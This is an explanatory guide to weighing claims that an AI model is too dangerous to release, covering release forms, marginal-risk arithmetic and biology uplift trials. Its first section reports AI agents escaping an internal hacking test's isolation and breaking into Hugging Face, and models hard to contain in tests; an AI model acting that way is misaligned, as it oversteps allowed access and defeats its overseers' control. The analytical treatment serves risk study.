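# How to judge claims that an AI model is too dangerous to release

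## What a danger claim is, and what a release decision decides

A danger claim is a public assertion that an AI model would enable serious harm if its developer released it in a given way. Developers sometimes give this as their reason for keeping a finished model from the public or selling it only to customers they have chosen. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set off a long debate with such a claim in 2019, when it held back its text generator GPT-2. Danger claims became frequent in 2026. In April, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. On 30 September, Google kept its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

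Readers usually have to judge a claim that a model is too dangerous to release without trying the model, relying largely on the word of the company that built it, tested it and hopes to sell it. Often they can't easily find out even what the company has held back. For example, on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that announced several delays at once. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the six-week delay applied to the public release of a model. The CNN story in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that it applied to the training of the next one.

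Together, the three accounts describe three decisions by Anthropic. It had paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable of their generation) because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block harmful requests, fell short of its own standard. It had limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. It had also moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Amodei called this step proactive and did not attribute it to any particular risk. Only the release pause rests on a claim about what members of the public might do with a model.

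### Misuse, and harm by the model itself

Misuse means that a person deliberately causes harm with a model. A model can also cause harm by acting against its instructions, without anyone intending harm. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped the isolation of an internal hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

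OpenAI never meant to release the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face hack, so keeping it from the public did not prevent the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, separately analysed the agents' behaviour, though OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July.

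News coverage conflates the two harms. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described internal models that had become difficult or impossible to contain in tests, which is a claim about control. Some of the people involved wanted to use future models only inside the companies, but that would do little about a model that misbehaves there. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Despite the alarm, neither company had suspended all its releases, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra only a week before, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

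Fears about a model's own conduct can still stop a public release. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September over unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU. But the remedies differ from those for misuse. To prevent misuse, a developer can vet its customers, train the model to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers over requests and watch accounts for suspicious activity. These measures are called safeguards. To address the model's own conduct, the developer has to change how it trains the model, how closely it monitors the model, or what the model can access from the machines it runs on.

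Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview assesses different dangers separately. It attributes the decision to withhold the model largely to cyber capabilities. It rates the risk from the model's own misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models, and judges that the risk of catastrophe from novel chemical or biological weapons would stay low even with general release. The same document thus makes a danger claim about hacking and comes close to denying one about new bioweapons. A claim that a model is too dangerous to release should therefore specify in whose hands it is dangerous, and for what.

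### The forms of release

Release is a matter of degree. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted the systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022 into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available to programmers through a cloud interface, downloadable, and fully open. In her scheme, developers at the hosted, cloud and downloadable levels also choose whether to give access to everyone or only to selected people. Four forms of release are enough for judging danger claims.

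| Form of release | Who can use the model | Who can test it | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff, or some of them | The developer and any outsiders it invites | Yes, by shutting the model down |
| Restricted access | Selected users, under conditions | Those users, within the permitted uses | Yes, by closing accounts, unless the weights have leaked |
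| Public access with safeguards | Anyone who signs up or pays | Anyone, but only with the safeguards switched on | Yes, by withdrawing or tightening the service |
| Open weights | Anyone with hardware that can run it | Anyone, with the safeguards removed if they wish | No |

Staged release is better understood as a way of moving through these forms than as a separate level, which is how Solaiman treats it. The developer makes a model available in steps, by size, function or group of users, and leaves time between steps to observe.

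The public has the least evidence about a model when its developer keeps it for internal use. Solaiman points out that developers of closed systems can show a flattering selection of results, and gives the example of image generators whose published samples contained only animals or human silhouettes. A developer can invite outsiders to test its model. Anthropic had several external groups, including government bodies, test Mythos Preview in areas that included hacking and weapons, but it still chose the groups.

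Restricted releases differ in how many users get access and who chooses them. Roughly 50 organisations received Mythos Preview at first, and in June Anthropic announced about 150 more, each of which had to meet entry conditions (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Access can also spread beyond the approved users, who can share a screen or a password, or pass on the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) if they hold them. Solaiman records that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked within 12 days.

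A developer can withdraw a hosted model after releasing it to the public. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). O'Brien reported that within days Anthropic had taken both offline to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, and that two weeks after the ban the government let Mythos 5 return to a limited group. But a developer cannot take back what users obtained while a model was available, such as working attack code.

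Open weights are different in kind, because the developer cannot switch the model off once people have downloaded it. They can strip out its content filters, and nobody can reliably track what they do with it. Even so, a download is of little use to someone who cannot run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release (what a developer makes available) from access (what people can in practice use). It estimates that running Meta's large open model Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight specialist processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more, while small models derived from the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer. These prices and models date from early 2025, but who can run an open model always depends on the hardware it needs, and this affects which attackers could use it first.

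A release decision settles who gets the model, with which controls, and whether the developer can reverse the decision later. It applies to the whole system, not just the model. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* that nobody can assess safety from the model alone, since the filters, interface and setting all affect what a user can do. A laboratory test of the bare model may therefore reveal little about the product on sale. Nor is a reassuring test of the product good evidence of what would happen if the model's weights were public.

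### The five parts of a danger claim

Anyone who says that a model is too dangerous to release is making five claims: the model has a certain ability, the ability is new, attackers would use it, defences would fail, and withholding the model would help. Each claim needs its own kind of proof. Anthropic asserted or implied all five in its April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic wrote that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. This claim about ability is the easiest of the five parts to check, at least for people with access to the model, because they can give it the task and see how it does.

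To show that the ability was new, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But an attacker can also use rival models, older tools and published instructions, so a large improvement over a company's last model may add little to what an attacker can already do.

Anthropic cited state-sponsored hacking from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and said cybercrime costs the world perhaps $500 billion a year, though it called the figure hard to estimate. This shows that attackers exist and have reasons to act, but not whether they would choose a new tool over methods that already work for them.

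Defences include both the safeguards on the model and the security of the world's software, which depends partly on how fast maintainers repair it. Anthropic said it had not yet developed its safeguards enough to block the most dangerous outputs. Both kinds of defence can change quickly, so a claim about defences is the most likely of the five to go out of date. Fable 5 was released to the public about two months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. The safeguards may have improved enough in that time, or the April statement may have been too strong. The launch alone doesn't show which, and in either case Mythos Preview may have been as capable as Anthropic described.

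Readers most easily take for granted the claim that withholding a model would help. Anthropic itself expected similar capabilities to spread before long, so by its own account holding the model back gave defenders time, and the benefit depended on how they used it. The delay can be brief. According to *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*, a summary by the trade outlet PYMNTS, in November 2026 OpenAI put models on open sale with cyber capabilities comparable to those it had restricted to vetted security teams two weeks earlier. "Comparable" is the outlet's word, and safeguards on the models that went on sale could explain why OpenAI treated them differently.

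The case for withholding needs all five parts to be true, so a reader can find each part plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. Suppose a reader gives each part an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming that the parts before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, and real claims come in degrees. The release decision also depends on the size of the harm, and a one-in-three chance of a very large harm may well justify a delay.

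Evidence also tends to support one part of a danger claim and not the others. This is true of the fears that Mills reported, which concern loss of control rather than misuse. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years, and the communities around Lean and Mathlib, a proof-checking language and its library, said that they had formally verified it. This is strong outside evidence of the model's ability, but, as Exame observed, it covers a piece of mathematics and not the model's safety in other uses. For the claim that such models escape control in internal tests, Mills had the word of people she could not name, so a reader can fully accept the ability and remain undecided about the rest.

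### Why a claim can be both hyped and true

A danger claim can be both hyped and credible, because a company can oversell a real danger. Arguments about these claims often treat the two as mutually exclusive. Somebody hypes a claim by presenting it more loudly or more broadly than the evidence allows, usually with something to gain, but the claim's credibility depends on the evidence.

Anthropic's position in November 2026 shows how little can be learned from a company's motive. Its shares had begun trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's essay, and its valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day before falling back to about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News. A show of caution might reassure regulators and customers, and it also suggests to investors that the product is powerful. Amodei wrote that the delays were costly, and postponing launches does lose a company sales.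 Caution can both help a company and lose it money, and neither effect shows whether the classifiers were good enough.

Anthropic argues for building powerful AI first so that a careful company sets the norms. In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, the computer scientist David Bau (2026) called this argument a little odd and even convenient, though he said he believed in the company and its people. In 2019, he had also wondered whether withholding GPT-2 was really meaningful. Convenience is a reason to examine a claim more closely, but it does not refute the claim.

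Neither a developer's sincerity nor its self-interest shows whether its claim of danger is true. A safety team may honestly believe that its model would transform the work of criminals because it has watched the model solve problems in a laboratory with the safeguards off. But the team would be wrong if criminals could already do the same with free tools, or would never get past the safeguards.

### Four verdicts

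Since the parts of a claim can fare differently, a plain "true" or "false" loses too much. Four verdicts cover the cases that arise:

- Supported: people other than the claimant have checked the evidence, and it bears out every part that the claim needs.
- Partly supported: the evidence bears out some parts, while others remain unproven or overstated. The verdict should name which.
- Unsupported: outsiders have had the chance to look, and they have found no good evidence for the claim, or have refuted a part without which no danger remains. An ability that anyone can already get elsewhere is the usual example.
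- Not yet testable: outsiders cannot run the decisive test, the wording is too vague to test, or the predicted harm has not had time to appear.

Missing evidence counts against a claim only if somebody was in a position to find it. If nobody was, the claim is "not yet testable" rather than "unsupported". Each verdict also applies only to a particular form of release on a particular date. A claim that is "supported" for open weights in April may be "unsupported" for a hosted service with good classifiers in June.

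Outside readers cannot yet test Amodei's statement that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were below standard, because the passage Johnson quotes gives neither the standard nor the classifiers' score against it. Anthropic has given three outside evaluators, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, what it calls "employee-like access" to its models. If they measure the classifiers and publish the results, readers may be able to test the statement.

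## Restating the claim so that it can be tested

Outsiders can test a danger claim only if they know who would do what with the model, what kind of access they would need, and how much worse the result would be than it is now. Companies and critics rarely supply all of this, so readers have to find the missing parts themselves. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for doing so. The paper covers models with open weights, and some of its 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host such models, including Meta and Hugging Face. But the steps come from threat modelling, a standard method in computer security, and they also work for a hosted model if the reader compares the world with and without it.

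### The six steps

The analyst first specifies the threat: the kind of misuse, who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency use different methods, so a finding about one may not hold for the other. Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse. The study of cyberattacks fell short at this first step because it described malware creation in very broad terms and did not clearly identify the attackers. Developers often skip this step too. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

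When a model's weights are open, one attacker can do the difficult work for many others. The safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models, describe this risk in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They distinguish four groups who might use a published model: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of an AI developer. They point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download. An analyst who considers only what an unskilled person can do alone would miss this risk.

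In the second and third steps, the analyst describes how much harm of this kind already occurs without the model, and what already prevents it. In their 2023 paper on pandemic pathogens, Gopal and colleagues did not examine how someone might attempt bioterrorism without a language model. Hazell, in a 2023 study of spear-phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to their recipients), hardly considered whether email services' built-in protections would stop the messages. Those protections can catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it.

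The fourth step is to find evidence of marginal risk, meaning harm that the model adds to what would happen anyway. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little. Musser's 2023 study showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it left out the cost of distribution, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was probably much larger. The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, including with new defences that use the model. The sixth is to state the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how attackers will adapt.

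Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Four offered no evidence of marginal risk, and four did not spell out their assumptions. The exception was a 2023 study of computer-generated child sexual abuse imagery by Thiel and colleagues. As a baseline, they found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 per cent of the material on the forums they examined. They traced most of the generated images to Stable Diffusion and explained why its open weights made watermarks and monitoring hard to enforce.

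Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study may still be right, but does not by itself show that open models raise the risk. Likewise, a developer's claim that has a gap is unproven but may still be true. Such gaps remain common. Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with a baseline, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

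### Why hacking and intimate imagery received opposite ratings

Kapoor and colleagues worked through all six steps for two harms. They rated the marginal risk of open models as low for automated vulnerability detection (searching software for flaws an attacker could exploit) and considerable for digitally altered intimate images of people who had not consented.

Attackers already had tools for finding flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. The authors knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search. Defenders could use the same models, had better access to their own systems, and could layer their protections so that a single flaw did not expose everything. Keeping the models closed would also have given only limited protection, because many people have good reasons to look for flaws in code, and a developer cannot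 easily tell their requests from an attacker's.

People could also fake intimate images before open models existed. They used Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open models let users train a version that depicted a specific person, and anyone could then use that version without special skill. The models ran on an iPhone or a MacBook, users easily got round the guardrails, and there were already real victims. Modified open-weight image generators have since become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

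Kapoor and colleagues gave hacking a low rating in February 2024. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that improved models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Anthropic's April 2026 claim about the hacking ability of AI models challenges the second assumption, so the old rating cannot be used to refute the claim. Anthropic was in effect trying to preserve the defenders' advantage in access by giving Mythos Preview to selected organisations first. The rating also applies only to finding flaws. Kapoor and colleagues treated writing malware as a separate threat, and complained that researchers often lump different threats together as "cybersecurity".

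### The arithmetic of marginal risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, treat the risk of a type of cyberattack as the product of four numbers: how many attackers there are, how often each of them attacks in a year, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The first two multiplied together give the number of attempts, which leaves a short formula:

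marginal risk = (attempts × success rate × harm per success, with the model) − (attempts × success rate × harm per success, without the model)

Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of break-in 1,000 times a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The table shows what a new model might change.

| Hypothetical case | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successes | Losses | Added by the model |
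|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | $2 million | – |
| Success rate rises | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | $3 million | $1 million |
| Attempts double | 2,000 | 2% | 40 | $4 million | $2 million |
| Both change | 2,000 | 3% | 60 | $6 million | $4 million |
| Attempts double, but defences improve | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | $2 million | $0 |

The higher success rate alone adds 10 successes and $1 million. If attempts also double, because the model attracts new attackers or saves existing ones time, the two changes together add 40 successes and $4 million, which is more than the sum of what each would add alone. In the last row, defenders use the model to repair their software and cancel out the whole increase.

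A typical danger claim leaves out the second half of the formula, the harm without the model, which can make the danger look larger than it is. When both the number of attempts and the success rate change, someone who makes this mistake blames the model for all 60 break-ins, although 20 would have happened anyway. Laboratory tests can make the danger look smaller than it is, because they measure something like the success rate and reveal little about how many people will try. In this example, a developer who measured only the success rate would find $1 million of the added $4 million.

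The claim should also state the added harm as an absolute amount. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks. A company that reports that its model doubles an attacker's chances of success should also report what those chances were without the model.

An attack consists of several steps, and Murray and colleagues assume that the attacker must complete all of them, so the overall success rate is the product of the success rates at each step. If attackers already complete one step nine times out of ten, a model that makes this step certain raises an overall success rate of 2 per cent to only about 2.2 per cent. An impressive result at one step, such as finding flaws, therefore matters most if attackers often fail at that step today.

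Murray and colleagues applied this method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In seven of them, the estimated damage was higher when attackers had the best AI of autumn 2025 than when they had no AI. The number of attackers contributed most to the increase in some scenarios, while the success rate or the damage contributed most in others.

These results demonstrate the method better than they measure the danger. The paper assumes that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, so its estimates do not apply to a hosted model whose safeguards work. For most scenarios, the estimates of what AI adds came from a language model playing the part of cybersecurity experts. For ransomware attacks on small firms, nine human experts also gave estimates, and they expected much larger increases in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The baseline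 figures were also weak, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. The paper advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, but argues that publishing them lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

Almost nothing that happens after a release could disprove the claim "This model could enable catastrophic hacks." Each part leaves a question open, and the answers below are invented to show how specific real answers need to be.

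| Words | Open question | A testable answer |
|---|---|---|
| "This model" | Which form of release, with which safeguards? | The hosted version, on sale to the public with its current safeguards |
| "could" | How likely is it, and by when? | It will happen within 12 months of release |
| "enable" | Compared with what? | The best open-weight model and existing hacking tools |
| "catastrophic" | How much harm? | At least 1,000 additional break-ins and $500 million in additional losses |
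| "hacks" | By whom, against whom, and how? | Ransomware gangs without specialists in exploiting flaws, attacking small firms through internet-facing software |

The full claim is that if the developer sells the hosted model to the public with its current safeguards, ransomware gangs without such specialists will break into at least 1,000 more small firms within 12 months than they would have with the best open-weight model and existing tools, causing at least $500 million in additional losses.

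Someone who has a worse event in mind, such as a long power cut, should name it, because it would involve different attackers and defences. The claim should also state the attacker's skill, which is easy to leave out. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), companies' own thresholds often don't specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert, and a company that tests without experts may underestimate the risk.

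Any of these findings would count against the rewritten claim:

- In a controlled trial, people with the gangs' level of skill break into test networks no more often with the new model than with the best open-weight one.
- Skilled testers with ordinary accounts cannot get working attack code past the safeguards.
- The model succeeds only under the guidance of an expert, and the gangs have none.
- Software maintainers repair the flaws before the gangs can exploit them.
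- A year after release, break-ins of this kind have not risen above their previous trend.

A developer or an invited tester could produce the first three before the release. A first month without an incident after release would be only weak evidence against the claim, since the claim allows a year. A success with the safeguards switched off would not confirm the claim.

### Objections to judging by marginal risk

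The baseline rises with each release. Suppose each of ten successive models adds 10 per cent to the existing risk. If losses start at $2 million a year, no single model adds as much as $500,000 to the annual total, but after ten releases that total is about $5.2 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that small increases in marginal risk from open-weight models can add up to a substantial increase in overall risk. The baseline can also rise quickly because, according to the report, the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

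Some companies have written a moving baseline into their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a clause under which a release probably adds little risk if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, warns that such clauses could increase the total risk. One company's weak safeguards can become another's reason for weakening its own. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a similar problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

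*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the concept of marginal risk as a justification for unacceptable risk-taking. It gives the example of three developers with independent risks of 80 per cent each. If all three could cause the same disaster, the chance of it is 96 per cent with two developers and 99.2 per cent with three. Each developer can then say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points to the risk from the other two, although the risk from any one of them alone would be intolerable.

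An analyst can meet much of this objection by using two baselines. A fixed baseline, such as the tools that existed in 2023, shows how far the danger has grown, which a government needs to know when it makes rules for the whole industry. A current baseline shows what withholding this model would change. Companies cause confusion when they do not specify which baseline they mean, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' policies are inconsistent on this. The fixed baseline will also become harder to study as attackers who work without AI become rare. Murray and colleagues already had to rely largely on figures from the previous two or three years.

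The framework by Tse and colleagues shows how hard the problem is to avoid. They match the amount of testing to how an open model compares with the best closed ones, and ask for only light checks on models far below that level. A developer could therefore get lighter checks for the same model by waiting until closed models had moved further ahead. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases compound. They keep fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, and recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has shifted the right threshold for release.

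The choice of baseline can also determine the answer. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI compared the model with leading Chinese open models and with a version of its own closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that the Chinese models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. The new model therefore added almost nothing to what those two Chinese models could do, but it might have added a great deal to what a novice could do with a search engine, since the best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

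For a release decision, the right baseline is whatever the attacker in the threat model could use on the day of release. That includes any model that anyone can download, but it includes a rival's model restricted to vetted customers only if the attacker could get an account. The same standard applies to the arguments over whether small models could find the flaws Mythos Preview found and over how Fable 5 compared with weaker models. Analysts can avoid choosing a convenient baseline by fixing it before they estimate what AI adds, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does. If the choice is open to dispute, they can report the result for several baselines.

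Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover unforeseen threats, compare the benefits of a release with the added risk, or count what people lose when a developer withholds a model. Some benefits enter the formula because defenders who use the model can lower the attackers' success rate. Others, such as cheaper software or faster medical research, need a separate estimate. Tse and colleagues tell developers to weigh added risk against added benefit, and accept that different people will reach different conclusions about the same model. A model that causes $4 million in additional losses and saves other people $10 million is still dangerous, and whether to release it depends partly on who bears the losses.

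## What tests of a model can show about misuse: biology and persuasion

Nobody can count the harm from a model before its release, so the success rates in the formula for marginal risk have to come from tests. Tests differ in how much of the path to harm they cover. Someone who wants to misuse a model has to get useful help from it, understand that help, carry out each step in the real world and evade anyone who tries to stop them. The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how much of this path they cover, starting with the least.

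| Evidence | What it measures | Why it may overstate the danger | Why it may understate the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected demonstration | Whether the model succeeded at least once | Somebody picked the success and left out the failures | Other users may find stronger uses |
| Question-and-answer benchmark | How often the model answers set questions correctly | A correct answer is only one step, and a novice may not know what to ask | A single answer leaves out what a user could learn over weeks of conversation |
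| Expert red-teaming | What specialists who play the attacker can get from the model | The specialists supply knowledge that most attackers lack | They have less time than a determined attacker |
| Controlled trial with people | How much better people do a task with the model than without it | The task may leave out the hardest steps | Participants may use the model badly, and a small trial can miss a real effect |
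| Trial of the whole task | How often people get from the first plan to the final result | The organisers may supply materials, and nobody tries to stop the participants | Real attackers may have more time, money or help |

This ranking shows how much each test covers, not how reliable it is. A trial of a whole task with a dozen participants can be weaker evidence than a benchmark with a thousand questions. In the upper rows, a reassuring result is also more conclusive than an alarming one. If specialists try hard and get no useful help from a model, a novice probably won't either, whereas a high benchmark score leaves all the later steps untested.

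Nobody can ethically test a whole biological attack, so researchers study parts of one with harmless substitutes. Tests of hacking can come closer to the whole task, because researchers can build simulated networks for a model to attack. Persuasion is even easier to test, because researchers can try to change people's minds and then ask them what they think.

### Biology on the screen

Models do very well on biology benchmarks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. But people usually fear that a model would give novices the abilities of experts, and a model's own score does not show what a novice could do with it.

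Two studies published in January 2024 tested people instead. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 15 groups played attackers planning a biological attack, some with a language model and others with only the internet. The plans made with a model were marginally less viable, and no group produced a workable one, according to the news site DailyAI. The research organisation RAND, which published the study, concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported that access to GPT-4 gave biology experts and students "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. That study had 100 participants and also used the internet as the comparison, according to The Decoder.

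Both studies thus had a sensible baseline, but Walsh (2024) argued that they were too limited to be conclusive. With only 15 groups, a few unusually able people could change the result. Neither study tested whether anyone could do the laboratory work, and OpenAI was judging its own product. The findings also became outdated quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level for biology.

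In 2025, Zhang and colleagues, from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people without a science background alternated between using several leading models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had a science background and could program, usually did one task each under one of the two conditions. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent.

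The paper's claim that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate is based on an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure. Novices with models were about 3.4 times as accurate as those without, which is still a large gain. On the virology test, novices scored 28 per cent with models and 5 per cent without. Experts scored 22 per cent, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI.

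Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent, while the novices using models scored 25 per cent. A benchmark score can therefore greatly overstate what an untrained user will get from a model, though it may be a better guide to what a more skilful user could get.

The models did not measurably help with one long virology task. Both groups had received the paper that documented the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed much of the advantage, because the models would otherwise have helped people find the right literature. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this task, so the explanation remains a guess.

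Nearly 90 per cent of the participants with models did not report difficulty getting past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the safeguards hardly hinder misuse. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants who had difficulty may not have mentioned it, and some participants had experience in testing language models. A proper test would record how often the safeguards blocked requests that they should have blocked.

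### Novices in the laboratory

Laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study in which people without laboratory experience attempted a complex procedure, using either ChatGPT o1 and the internet or the internet alone. The study was too small to give a statistically significant result.

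Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models.

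Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The main outcome was completion of the three middle tasks, which Hong and colleagues call the core sequence. They had registered this outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

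Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference was far from statistically significant.

The other results were more favourable to the models. The model group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was significant across all participants. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with models and 55 per cent without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, this gap was somewhat larger and was significant. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that access to models improved performance on this task, but they did not correct for testing several outcomes, which raises the chance of a false positive. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the model group than of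 the other group got that far.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a new statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by about 1.3, and the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval for the second figure ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI access may have lowered the success rate by about a quarter, left it unchanged or more than doubled it, although the estimated probability of some improvement was about 85 per cent. These estimates deserve less weight than the registered result because researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data have more freedom to find a pattern.

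The trial's records suggest why the models helped so little. In the DNA assembly task, they often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Two-fifths of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

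Zhang and colleagues tested models from the same period and found large gains on written problems, so success on those problems did not translate directly into success in the lab. The comparison is rough because the two studies had different participants and tasks, but it is still a reason to give less weight to a danger claim that rests only on biology benchmarks.

The trial had links to the industry whose products it tested. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund it and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Staff of several AI companies advised on the design. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over the study's design or conduct. The researchers also published their plan, code and analysis, so outsiders can check whether they changed the question after seeing the results.

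### What the trial could have detected

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of people would complete the core sequence without models and 40.4 per cent with them. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12 and 27 per cent. All these figures were much too high. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had far less power than planned.

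The trial had roughly an 80 per cent chance, a common standard, of detecting a rise in the true success rate from 6.6 per cent without models to 20 per cent with them. At those rates, with 76 or 77 people in each group, chance alone would typically shift the measured difference by about 5.4 percentage points. An 80 per cent chance of detection requires a true difference about 2.5 times as large as this error, or 13.4 points.

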